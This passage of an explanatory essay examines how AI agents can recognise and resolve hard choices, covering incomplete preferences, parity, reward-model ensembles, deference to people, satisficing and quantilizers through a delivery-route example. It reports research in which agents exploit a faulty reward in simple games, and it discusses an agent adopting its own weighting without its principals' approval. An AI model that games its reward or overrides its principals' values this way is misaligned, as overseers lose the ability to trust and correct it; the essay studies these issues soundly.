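|---|---|---|
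| A over B | 50% | 68% |
| B over A− | 50% | 68% |
| A over A− | 100% | 82% |

The model has to give A a much higher reward than A−, and it fits the data best when B's reward is halfway between them. It therefore ranks A above B and B above A−, although the user has neither preference. An agent trained on this reward would give something up to move from B to A.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models a person who has two utilities and, when forced to choose, combines them using a relative weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next. The person is perfectly rational, but an observer, such as an AI assistant, that assumes a single utility will see random errors. The apparent error is proportional to the difference between the two utilities' gains from the choice, so it tends to be large when one gains and the other loses,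 as with A and B, and is zero when both gain the same amount, as with A and A−.

The paper connects this to supervision, where an assistant can act at once, do nothing or let the person decide. If the assistant is certain what the person wants and thinks the person makes errors, it never defers, because deferring only adds a chance of a mistake. In 1,000 simulated cases, an assistant that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. To fix this, the paper proposes letting people answer that they cannot compare two options, and giving the assistant several utilities instead of one. Deferring to a rational person is then never a dominated choice.

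The paper concludes that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start". This conclusion is too strong as a claim about deference, because the argument assumes both forced choices and an assistant with no uncertainty. An assistant that represents its uncertainty may still defer to a person who seems to make errors, according to the paper's own results. The argument is stronger as a criticism of the data, as the false ranking of A, B and A− shows.

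Some inconsistent answers may have a cause other than a gap. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people who rate AI outputs often have no opinion and answer anyway, or make up a preference on the spot. Using two data sets of human feedback, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. But they accept that someone who chooses one answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference on which developers can reasonably train a model.

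Developers should discard an answer from someone with no opinion but record a gap, because a gap is a fact about what the person values. They can distinguish the two cases by including pairs in which one option is better in every respect, such as A and A−. A person with a gap between A and B will still choose A over A− every time, while a person answering at random will not. Repeating the same question does not separate the cases, since both people will sometimes change their answer. Removing everyone who wavers between A and B would also remove people who understand the trade-off but have no exact weighting for it.

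## Acting on clear reasons when objectives conflict

An agent can have a conclusive case for one option without an exact weighting of its objectives. Suppose the delivery agent can also use route C, which takes six hours and costs $150. C costs $50 more than A and saves four hours, or $12.50 per hour saved. The firm values an hour at $15 to $25, so C is better than A at every rate the firm accepts. The agent therefore has a clear reason to choose C over A, even though C costs more and so does not Pareto-dominate A.

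The clear-reasons requirement says that an agent must choose X over Y whenever every acceptable weighting of its objectives favours X.

| Route | Hours | Bill | Total at $15 an hour | Total at $20 an hour | Total at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $100 | $250 | $300 | $350 |
| A− | 10 | $110 | $260 | $310 | $360 |
| B | 6 | $180 | $270 | $300 | $330 |
| C | 6 | $150 | $240 | $270 | $300 |

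C has the lowest total in every column, so the agent must take it. If C is full, the agent must avoid A− but may take either A or B, since A is better at $15 and B is better at $25.

The strictness of the requirement depends on the range of weightings. If the firm accepted every positive hourly rate, one route would beat another at every rate only if it Pareto-dominated the other. If the firm accepted a single rate, the requirement would be a full ranking. Any range in between rules out more choices than Pareto dominance does and fewer than a full ranking would. Narrowing the range can add clear reasons but never removes one.

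The requirement compares two options at a time, which makes it permissive when there are more than two. Suppose C is full and a new route, M, takes eight hours and costs $145. Its totals are $265, $305 and $345 at rates of $15, $20 and $25 an hour. M beats B at $15 and A at $25, so the agent has no clear reason to choose either of them over M. Yet at every rate, A or B is better than M. A stricter rule, which Hare's prospectism applies to gambles, would allow only routes that are best at some acceptable rate. This rule suits a firm with many parcels, because sending half by A and half by B averages eight hours and $140, which is $5 cheaper than M for the same average time. For a single parcel, M is a reasonable compromise because it is never more than $15 worse than the best route, while A and B can each be $20 worse.

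### Permissible orderings and parity

In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) give a general theory of how to compare options when several criteria matter. There is usually a range of admissible weights for the criteria, and each set of weights produces one permissible ordering of the options. X is better than Y if every permissible ordering ranks X higher. The two are equally good if every ordering ranks them equal, and incommensurable if the orderings disagree.

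On this definition, "better" is transitive as long as each ordering is transitive. If every ordering puts X above Y and Y above Z, then every ordering puts X above Z. An agent that prefers one option to another only when it has a clear reason therefore can't have circular preferences.

Hájek and Rabinowicz also measure how far the orderings agree. If the firm's rates are spread evenly from $15 to $25, B beats A− at 75% of them and beats A at 50%. Hájek and Rabinowicz call X "almost better" than Y when nearly all the orderings favour X.

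Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that "almost better" can form a cycle, which is a reason not to let an agent act on it. Suppose there are ten routes and ten orderings. The first ordering ranks the routes from 1 to 10, the second starts at 2 and puts 1 last, and so on. For each route from 1 to 9, nine of the ten orderings rank it above the next route, and nine also rank route 10 above route 1.

The percentages also depend on the scale used for the rates. The firm's range could equally be written as 2.4 to 4 minutes per dollar, and if the rates are spread evenly on that scale, B beats A− at only 64% of them. An option that beats another at every rate in the range does so on both scales.

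The philosopher Ruth Chang explains such cases differently. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she describes a hard choice as one where each alternative is better in some relevant respects, yet neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Ignorance does not explain all of these choices. Someone tasting a lemon sorbet and an apple pie can judge as well as anyone which tastes better to them right now, but may find neither better, even after adding whipped cream to the pie. The lack of a common unit does not explain these choices either. No unit measures what a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement contribute to someone's well-being, but the achievement obviously contributes more.

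Chang also denies that the alternatives are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. An imagined series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, runs from Michelangelo to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to that last sculptor. If one small step along a single dimension can't make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart is comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Chang concludes that the two artists are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

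Which account is right makes little difference to an agent that only has to detect hard choices. Rabinowicz even defines two options as on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. The accounts differ more over what the agent may do next. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, holds that incomparability can make it permissible to flip a coin between two options, but that parity never can. But if it is permissible to prefer either option, it is hard to see why picking one at random would be wrong.

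### Why standard optimisers miss hard choices

In *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, the first version of *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that people can recognise hard choices but current learned agents can't, because of how they optimise. Wang calls this the Identification Problem, and it affects each of the usual methods for handling several objectives.

A weighted sum turns every hard choice into a ranking or a tie. It cannot represent a case where neither option is better and adding $10 to one bill would not change that.

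A Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates, has the opposite fault. It does not distinguish hard choices from easy ones. Choosing between only A and B is hard and choosing between only A and C is easy, but in each case both options are on the front.

Policy entropy is high for ties, gaps and random error. But it can be low despite a gap if training happened to make the agent always choose A.

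The argument about Pareto fronts depends on which objectives the designer chooses. Suppose that instead of hours and dollars, the agent's two objectives are the total at $15 an hour and the total at $25 an hour. C is better than A on both totals, so A drops off the front when C is available. A and B are each better on one total, so both stay on the front when they are the only routes. Except for pairs that tie at one end of the range, this front matches the clear-reasons requirement. Pareto methods therefore miss hard choices only when nobody has told the agent which exchange rates are acceptable.

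Wang argues that the Identification Problem leads to three alignment problems:

- Blockage: developers cannot make an agent pursue several objectives without a fixed exchange rate if its design needs one.
- Untrustworthiness: users cannot tell whether the agent chose for a good reason or because of an arbitrary weight.
- Unreliability: when people have to choose between options they cannot rank, their answers are a poor guide to their values, and an agent that learns from those answers may learn preferences that nobody has.

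The case for unreliability is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on how the agent combines its objectives. In the earlier example, a user picked at random between A and B and between B and A−, and the fitted reward model ranked A above B and B above A−. An agent with a better decision rule would still learn that ranking from the data.

### An ensemble that acts only on agreement

As a remedy, Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models that each weight the objectives differently. The agent acts if all the models score the same option highest, and otherwise treats the choice as hard. The results below are for three models in which an hour is worth $15, $20 and $25.

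| Menu | Model at $15 | Model at $20 | Model at $25 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A− | A | A | A | Choose A |
| A, B | A | Tie | B | Hard choice |
| A−, B | A− | B | B | Hard choice |
| A, C | C | C | C | Choose C |
| A, A−, B | A | A or B | B | Reject A−; hard choice between A and B |
| A, A−, B, C | C | C | C | Choose C |

The ensemble passes the small-improvement test because the choice between A and B stays hard when A's bill rises by $10. It can also detect a true tie, because all three models would then give both routes the same total.

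Each member of the ensemble maximises a score, but no single score per route can reproduce the group's verdicts. A and A− would both have to tie with B, and so with each other, yet the group prefers A to A−. An agent with one score per option therefore does face the Identification Problem, meaning that it can't identify hard choices. The ensemble avoids this using only ordinary optimisers and a program that compares their answers, so the problem is a limit of a common design and not of machines in general.

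Unanimity also avoids the problem posed by Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that combine several complete rankings of three or more options into one complete ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair using only the members' rankings of that pair, it must always copy one particular member's strict preferences. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) observes that the theorem does not apply when preferences may be incomplete. The unanimity rule meets both conditions without copying any one member, but it leaves some pairs unranked. *Graph Aggregation* also describes a variant of the theorem for incomplete preferences that must have a best or worst option, so a designer who always requires a winner may face the same problem.

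### Who sets the range

The ensemble can misjudge the firm's reasons if its weightings are wrong. If the three models used $18, $20 and $22, they would all rank B above A−, since the break-even rate is $17.50. The agent would then act on a clear reason that the firm does not have. If the ensemble included a model at $10, that model would rank A above C, and the agent would miss a clear reason that the firm does have. The agent's output would not reveal the mistake in either case.

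An agent can find the range by working backwards from a few firm judgments. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that start with a class of possible preference models and discard those that conflict with what the user has said. The user "necessarily" prefers X to Y if every remaining model ranks X above Y. The delivery firm might say that it prefers B to a ten-hour route costing $120, which implies that four hours are worth more than $60. It might also say that it prefers a ten-hour route costing $80 to B, which implies that four hours are worth less than $100. These two answers give the range of $15 to $25 an hour without anyone having to name a rate.

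However, some rates remain in a range found this way because the firm has no exact price for an hour, and others may remain because nobody has asked the question that would rule them out. The models disagree in both cases, so an agent can tell them apart only by asking more questions and seeing whether the range keeps shrinking. The difference matters on Chang's view, because a coin flip may be an acceptable response to uncertainty but not to a hard choice.

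The range also has sharp ends. A six-hour route for $159 breaks even with A at $14.75 an hour, so the agent must prefer it to A. If the route costs $161, the break-even rate is $15.25 and the agent may take either. The firm's view is probably not precise enough to justify treating the two prices so differently.

Learned reward models add their own errors. At $15 an hour, C is only $10 better than A, so a model that errs by more than $10 in A's favor will break the agreement and make an easy choice look hard. Developers could allow for such errors by requiring only nine models out of ten to agree, but that rule produced a circle among ten routes.

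Members can also agree when they should not. If developers train every member on the same forced choices and vary only the random starting point, all of them may learn the same false preference for A over B. If every member ignores damage to the parcel, they will all choose the open truck from the earlier example over the padded van to save $1. Designers therefore need to deliberately give the members different weightings and make sure that each member includes everything the user cares about.

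### Whether the argument applies to language models

People increasingly use language models to make choices, so it matters whether the models can detect a hard choice, even if Wang is right to doubt that they make decisions at all. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of orderings often predicts models' choices better than a single ordering, which is some evidence that the models contain something like an ensemble. But in that mixture each answer comes from one ordering, so the model acts on one weighting without checking whether the others agree. Someone could add this check outside the model by asking it the same question many times, estimating the orderings from its answers, and acting only where they all agree.

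A model's orderings may not match the range people would accept. Chawla and colleagues estimated an effective number of 2.57 orderings for human respondents and 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas about a runaway car. With an ensemble drawn from Gemma's answers, almost no choice about whom the car should hit would count as hard. The same model had an effective number of 3.12 orderings on the question of which joke is funnier.

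A language model could instead work out explicitly whether a clear reason exists. Hosseini and colleagues tested a simple form of this by giving models a list of comparisons and asking whether one item was preferred to another. The correct answer is yes if a chain of stated comparisons leads from the first item to the second, and unknown if no chain connects them in either direction. When there was no chain, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give a definite answer anyway, for example by counting how many items each one beat, or to reject the question as badly specified. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and report that two items were incomparable when a chain existed.

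An agent that makes the first error will force hard choices, and one that makes the second will overlook clear reasons. Ordinary software can check for a chain, or compare totals at $15 and $25, without making either error. It would be sensible to have the language model collect the hours and bills and leave the comparison to a program.

### Picking arbitrarily

An agent that has identified a hard choice still has to resolve it. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem and considers three responses: picking arbitrarily, deferring to a person, and revising the agent's objectives.

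Picking takes the least effort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one theory of justified choice, maximisation, requires only that the chosen option be no worse than any other, so it permits either A or B. The possible loss is also limited, because the wrong choice between A and B costs at most $20 at every rate the firm accepts. Over a series of choices, the agent has to remember what it has turned down, so that its picks do not add up to a dominated result.

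How an agent picks between options it can't rank can matter a great deal when its choices affect people. If a hiring agent can't rank two candidates and always takes the first on an alphabetical list, it will keep favouring people whose names come early in the alphabet. A random draw gives both candidates an equal chance.

Chang objects that a coin flip ignores something only the chooser can supply. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper, Chang compares AI systems to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a certain person or move to a certain city. None of these choices has to be bad, but a child who always follows the parents' advice gives up some rational agency. This objection is persuasive for careers and marriages but much less so for delivering parcels. Chang's rule also concerns only how the options relate to each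 other, and Chang treats saving time as a separate basis for choosing. The rule therefore leaves room for a delivery agent to flip a coin because asking would take too long.

### Asking a person

Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them to people, because people can commit to an option and, on Chang's view, a commitment creates a new reason in that option's favour. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives the example of someone choosing a life partner from Tom, Dick and Harry, who are on a par. If the person commits to Harry, he becomes the best partner for them. On this account, a machine that decides for the person removes their chance to make one option better by committing to it.

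A team led by Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes is building systems of this kind. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a recruitment tool that flags hard choices between candidates. The hiring committee then clarifies which values matter most, and its answer shapes the decision and how the algorithm treats later ones. The team is also developing an app that uses language models to guide people through their own hard choices, asking which commitments they could make to settle them. The project lasts only a year and uses simplified "toy" models.

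An agent can also defer by offering a shortlist. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) considers a planner that knows only roughly how a user weighs time against cost, and so returns a set of plans. One measure of such a set is how many of its plans are best under some weighting. When all weights were equally likely, a hybrid search method contributed more such plans than a simpler sampling method in 15 of 20 travel-planning problems. If C is full, such a shortlist would contain A and B but not A− or M.

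Wang argues that keeping a human in the loop is insufficient in many settings where agents operate. A self-driving car may have less than a second to act, which leaves no time to ask a person, and a dispatcher who receives hundreds of questions a day will probably start approving them without much thought. A person who is asked may also not commit to any option. The Institute for Ethics in AI notes that people also "drift" into an option, which then remains merely on a par with the others.

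Some choices are also painful enough that people might reasonably want to hand them over to a machine. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it can be good if nobody is fully responsible for a machine's decision. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two patients might be better off not having to choose between them. But somebody still has to decide beforehand how the machine should choose, even if the decision is to draw lots. That person carries some of the responsibility, although they never face the two patients.

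Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and not on the stakes. Structure does determine whether a person has anything to settle. For example, the firm has nothing to add to the choice between A and C. But the stakes help determine whether asking is worthwhile. If a question takes $5 of a dispatcher's time and the wrong choice costs at most $20, asking about every parcel will use up much of what it could save. Asking once whether the firm can narrow its hourly rate would be cheaper, since the answer would apply to every later parcel. However, the firm might name a figure just to stop the questions.

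### Revising the objectives

People sometimes resolve a hard choice by thinking about what they want and changing their goals. Wang argues that current AI agents can't do this on their own, so without outside help they can only pick an option arbitrarily.

*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) formally models how such a change could work. An agent's preferences depend on which considerations motivate it and on a "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of considerations. When a new consideration begins to motivate the agent, its preferences can change even though the weighing relation stays the same. For example, a delivery agent that starts to care about emissions might come to prefer B to A because B's lorries are electric. The model assumes that the agent's ranking is complete before and after the change, so the agent has no hard choices to resolve.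 It also does not explain why an agent with a gap in its ranking should adopt one consideration rather than another.

A programmer could easily make the delivery agent adopt a rate of $22 an hour after taking B and use it from then on. The agent's later choices would be consistent with one another, and it would never act against a clear reason, because clear reasons hold at every rate in the range. It is less clear whether the agent has the authority to make this change, since the time and money belong to the firm and nobody there decided that an hour was worth $22. Chang would add that the agent has only stored a number and has not committed to anything.

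Revision also hides the conflict it resolves. After adopting $22, the agent prefers B to both A and A− and no longer reports these choices as hard. That may not matter for parcels, but an agent that balances helpfulness against privacy could adopt a weighting in one conversation and apply it to millions of others without anyone noticing. Wang accepts that this kind of autonomy involves trade-offs. A more cautious design would let the agent propose a new weighting and leave the decision to the people it works for, much as the Oxford recruitment tool lets a hiring committee change how the algorithm ranks later candidates.

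## Satisficing agents and global orderings of outcomes

An agent that can't weigh its objectives precisely could choose an option that is good enough rather than look for the best one, which economists call satisficing. Satisficing seems to require much less than a global ordering, which is a single complete and transitive ranking of all outcomes. How much less depends on what counts as good enough. The usual satisficing rules all let an agent choose dominated options.

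### Simon's model

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that people can't do what the standard theory requires, which is to put a value on every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and often know their probabilities. In Simon's alternative, an outcome has a value of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The agent identifies some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all among them. It doesn't have to compare two satisfactory outcomes or estimate any probabilities. A chess player, for example, can look for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent does. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, which allow about 10²⁴ sequences of sixteen moves, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

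The model also covers several goals. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon’s bounded rationality*, write an outcome's values as (V₁, …, Vₙ) and the thresholds as (k₁, …, kₙ). The outcome is satisfactory if Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every goal i. Simon complained that the classical theory "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples". With separate thresholds, someone choosing between jobs can set minimums for salary and climate without deciding how much extra salary would make up for worse weather.

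There may be several satisfactory options or none. Simon suggested that people take the first satisfactory option they find. He also suggested that their standards rise when such options are easy to find and fall when they are not.

Lowering several standards at once reintroduces trade-offs. Suppose the delivery agent must stay within 8 hours and $140, but the only available routes are A (10 hours, $100) and C (6 hours, $150), and neither passes. If the agent raises its cost limit by $10 for every hour it adds to its time limit, C passes first, when the limits reach 9 hours and $150. If it adds only $2 per hour, A passes first, when the limits reach 10 hours and $144. The ratio works like an hourly rate, even though nobody chose it for that purpose.

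### Four satisficing rules

People use "satisficing" for at least four different rules. The table applies each to the delivery agent, with totals calculated at $20 an hour.

| Rule | What the agent may choose | What it has to rank |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Any route with a total of at most $320 | Two levels, pass and fail |
| First acceptable option | The first route it finds with a total of at most $320 | The same two levels |
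| Margin | Any route within $15 of the lowest total | Every route, by its total |
| Threshold per objective | Any route within 12 hours and $200 | Pass or fail on each objective |

A fixed threshold produces a global ordering with only two levels, because all the satisfactory routes tie and so do all the unsatisfactory ones. A separate threshold for each objective does the same if the agent treats every route that exceeds at least one limit as equally bad. Such a two-level ordering is complete without an exchange rate between hours and dollars.

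An agent that takes the first acceptable option has the same ranking, but its choice also depends on the order in which it searches. If a booking site moves B ahead of A, the agent switches from A to B.

The margin rule doesn't save the agent any work, since it has to score every route to find the lowest total. The rule is deliberately coarse, which a designer might want because the scores are imprecise or to leave room for considerations they omit.

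### Dominated choices and their repair

With limits of 12 hours and $200, routes A, A− and B all pass. The agent may therefore book A−, which takes as long as A and costs $10 more. The other rules have the same defect. A−'s total of $310 is below the fixed threshold of $320 and, if C is full, within $15 of the lowest total. An agent that takes the first acceptable route will book A− if the site lists it first. If it stops before it has seen A, one could argue that A was not yet available to it, but this argument doesn't apply when both routes are on the screen.

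The agent may also ignore clear reasons to choose one option over another. Route C is better than route A at every hourly rate the firm accepts, but both are within the limits, so the agent may take A.

A simple repair is for the agent to first discard every option that another available option dominates, then choose among the remaining options that are good enough. Here the agent discards A−, because A dominates it, and keeps both A and B. This requires only a partial ordering, since the agent never has to rank A against B.

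The repair always leaves the agent an option, because dominance is never cyclic. It also never rules out the last acceptable route. If A− is within the limits, so is any route that dominates it, because that route is at least as fast and at least as cheap. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) denies that a choice is justified just because it is no worse than any other option, but here the option must also be good enough.

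Extending the repair to clear reasons takes more care. Suppose the limits are 12 hours and $140, and the available routes are A and C. If the agent first discards A because C is better at every rate, and then rejects C because C costs $150, it has no route left. The agent should apply the limits first and compare only the routes that pass.

Comparing options also takes effort that satisficing was meant to save. As a compromise, an agent that has found an acceptable route could check only whether another carrier offers the same route for less. The repair also works for only one choice at a time, so to resist non-forcing money pumps, the agent still has to remember what it has given up.

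### Drift under the margin rule

Suppose options X, Y and Z score 10, 9.5 and 9, and the agent may choose any option that scores within 0.6 of the best one on the menu.

| Menu | Permitted choices |
|---|---|
| X, Y | X or Y |
| Y, Z | Y or Z |
| X, Z | X |
| X, Y, Z | X or Y |

If "permitted to choose either" means indifference, the agent is indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z but prefers X to Z, so its indifference is not transitive. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a semiorder. The agent's strict preferences are still transitive, and so never form a cycle, because each one requires a difference of more than 0.6 and two such differences add up to more than 1.2.

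But if the agent owns X, it may swap X for Y and then Y for Z, even though it would have refused to swap X for Z directly. If the options continued downwards in steps of 0.5, twenty acceptable swaps could take it from a score of 10 to 0. The agent can prevent this drift by applying the margin to the best score it could have had so far. Once it has owned X, it will then refuse anything below 9.4, including Z.

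A preferential gap produces this same pattern of choices among A, B and A−, so the pattern alone doesn't show that an agent lacks a single score. A smaller price difference can distinguish the two cases. If the options are route A and the same route for $1 more, an agent with a gap between time and money will always take the cheaper one, while an agent with a $15 margin may take either.

### Whether an agent can rationally take less than the best

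Philosophers disagree about whether it is ever rational to take an option while knowing that a better one is available. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, finds it hard to see the point of doing so when the options are already ranked. He defends satisficing as a rule for ending a search. A satisficer in a cafeteria takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimiser may stop early too, but only if the chance of finding a better meal, multiplied by the benefit of finding one, is less than what they would lose by looking further. The satisficer doesn't need to know any of these quantities. He adds that people who satisfice about small things, such as toothpaste, may be doing the best they can for their lives as a whole.

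A maximiser can calculate what counts as good enough. Simon gives a general method for someone selling a house. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days, and each offer is equally likely to be $140,000, $150,000 or $160,000. On the last day the seller has to accept any offer, which brings in $150,000 on average. On the second day the seller should therefore accept $150,000 or more. This policy brings in about $153,300 on average, so on the first day the seller should accept only $160,000. Simon argued that sellers seldom know the probabilities of future offers, so they start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

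In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum uses a similar sale to pose a dilemma. It seems reasonable to accept $150,000 even if a higher offer would probably come later. But if a buyer writes down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, it would be absurd to take the lower one. If $150,000 being good enough justifies accepting it in the first case, it should also justify accepting it in the second. The obvious difference is that waiting for a higher offer is stressful and takes time. But then a maximiser can also explain the first choice, because the seller gives up some money for peace of mind.

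Tenenbaum defends satisficing for goals that are vague and take a long time to achieve. For example, Mary wants to run a marathon, but she hasn't decided which one or how fast she must run. Tenenbaum argues that maximising isn't possible for many of the actions that serve such a goal, so a rational person needs a satisficing rule to pursue it. This is a good defence of satisficing in long projects, but it doesn't justify an agent choosing A− when it knows A is available.

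Tucker (2016) argues in *How to think about satisficing* that most people who claim to defend satisficing are defending something else. For example, someone who helps their own family when they could do more good elsewhere may still want to do as much good as possible, but they accept less because of a competing reason. A true satisficer has no competing reason and accepts less because it wants only enough.

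Critics reject this based on two claims. The first is that if one option is better than another, there is some reason to choose it. The second is that going against a reason is appropriate only if something else counts against the choice it supports. Tucker accepts the first claim but not the second, because some reasons may justify a choice without requiring it. He proposes that people must take improvements they need in order to be well off, unless something counts against doing so, but that further improvements are optional.

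Ben Bradley (not the Bradley who defends Suzumura consistency) objects that this permits people to do worse for no reason. Tucker replies with a choice between 9 million units of well-being and 9 million and one. Tucker argues that the 9 million units are an excellent reason to take the smaller amount and the same reason to take the larger, just as a hungry donkey has the same reason to go to either of two identical bales of hay. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because the larger amount offers an extra unit, while neither bale offers anything extra. Tucker describes the dispute as a kind of stalemate, with no good argument on either side.

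Designers don't have to settle whether choosing A− is irrational. If people may decline a benefit they don't need, it is because the benefit is theirs. An agent that chooses A− wastes the firm's money, not its own, so the firm can forbid that choice even if it would not be irrational for a person spending their own $10.

### Maximising the chance of being good enough

A designer might try to build a satisficing agent by training it to meet a threshold as reliably as possible. This produces an expected-utility maximiser. Let the utility be 1 if a parcel arrives within 12 hours and 0 if it doesn't. The expected utility of a plan is then

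1 × P(on time) + 0 × P(late) = P(on time),

so an agent that maximises the chance of meeting the threshold also maximises expected utility.

Such an agent always has a reason to do more. Suppose the firm needs one copy of a document to arrive within 12 hours, and each carrier has an independent 95% chance of delivering its copy by then. Hiring two carriers raises the chance that at least one copy arrives in time to 99.75%, and hiring three raises it to about 99.99%. If the utility ignores cost, the agent will hire every carrier it can find. Yet it may also book A− instead of A, since both have the same chance of arriving on time.

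By contrast, an agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success can settle for one carrier, although it may also hire ten. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) makes the same distinction for an agent that makes paperclips. An agent with a target of nine expected paperclips is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. An agent that maximises a utility with an upper limit might instead count its paperclips over and over, because each count makes it slightly more certain of how many it has made.

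### Quantilizers

The best-known satisficing design for AI is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer picks at random from the top few per cent of some distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. One such distribution is how often people take each action. The design is meant to do better than people usually do while avoiding extreme actions that look good only because the utility function omits something.

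Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and let q be the fraction of the distribution from which the agent picks. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the quantilizer's probabilities as

- D(a)/q for actions that score above the cut-off;
- whatever probability remains for the action at the cut-off;
- 0 for actions that score below it.

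No action is more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. If the hidden harm from an action is never negative, the expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent sampled actions from the base distribution.

For example, an agent might learn from a firm's dispatchers, who book an uninsured courier 1% of the time. The courier looks cheapest, but the agent's score leaves out an average loss of $1,000 per booking. The other three options have no hidden costs.

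| Option | Share of past bookings | Apparent saving | Chance with q = 0.5 | Chance with q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured courier | 1% | $50 | 2% | 5% |
| Open truck | 9% | $30 | 18% | 45% |
| Standard van | 40% | $20 | 80% | 50% |
| Padded van | 50% | $0 | 0% | 0% |

The next table gives the averages per booking.

| Policy | Apparent saving | Hidden loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
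| Copy the dispatchers | $11.20 | $10 | +$1.20 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.5 | $22.40 | $20 | +$2.40 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.2 | $26 | $50 | −$24 |
| Maximise | $50 | $1,000 | −$950 |

Quantilizing does better here than both copying and maximising, but only with a suitable q, which a designer who doesn't know the hidden loss can't calculate. Rewarding the agent for resembling the dispatchers is not a substitute for quantilizing because, as Carey explains in *When to use quantilization*, an agent that maximises a mixture of score and resemblance still settles on one action, and that action could have any amount of hidden loss.

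Taylor proved that quantilizing gives the best possible guarantee when hidden effects can only make actions worse than they look. Carey showed that the result depends on this assumption. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either copying or maximising has the better guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, using human play as the base distribution. In one, the agent was supposed to make a hopping robot travel as far as possible but was rewarded for leaning forward. Agents trained to maximise the faulty reward exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. But compared with agents that only copied people, quantilizers did substantially better only in the hopping robot game, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball,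 the only game in which the theory gives a guarantee.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because an agent that quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.5 can make a harmful series of actions up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under the base distribution. Ranking complete policies instead would avoid this, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for decisions over many steps that is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

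Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that making an agent optimise less strongly is worthwhile, because this weakens all of the agent's planning, not just the harmful part. The paper presents limiting how far ahead an agent optimises as more promising.

Quantilizers also violate dominance. If dispatchers book A and A− equally often, a quantilizer with q = 0.8 takes A− three times in eight. Discarding dominated options first would fix this but weaken the guarantee. If the discarded options make up half of the base distribution, the remaining ones become twice as likely before the agent quantilizes, so the limit on how much the agent can multiply an option's base probability rises from 1/q to 2/q. The weaker guarantee matters because A may be $10 cheaper for a reason the score leaves out, such as a careless driver. A designer has to decide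 whether to trust the listed objectives enough to enforce dominance on them.

### Agents that aim for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proposes agents that don't maximise anything as their main goal. The user specifies an "aspiration", a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of several quantities. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent never combines the quantities into one number. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* introduces the simplest version, in which the agent makes the expected value of one variable equal to a target.

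At each step, the agent freely picks a candidate action and finds other actions that would bring the expected totals back towards the aspiration. It then chooses at random among the candidate and these other actions, with probabilities that keep the expected totals within the aspiration and make the candidate as likely as possible. It then works out a new aspiration for the rest of the task. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will fulfil any achievable aspiration if the environment is finite, no situation can recur, and the agent knows how the environment works.

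The guarantee applies only to averages. If the firm wants an expected time of 7 to 8 hours, the agent can meet it by choosing the ten-hour route A with a probability between 25% and 50% and the six-hour route B otherwise, even though every parcel then takes either six or ten hours. The agent accepts this mixture but neither route on its own. An expected-utility maximiser that strictly prefers acceptable plans to unacceptable ones could not do this. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that make the totals vary less.

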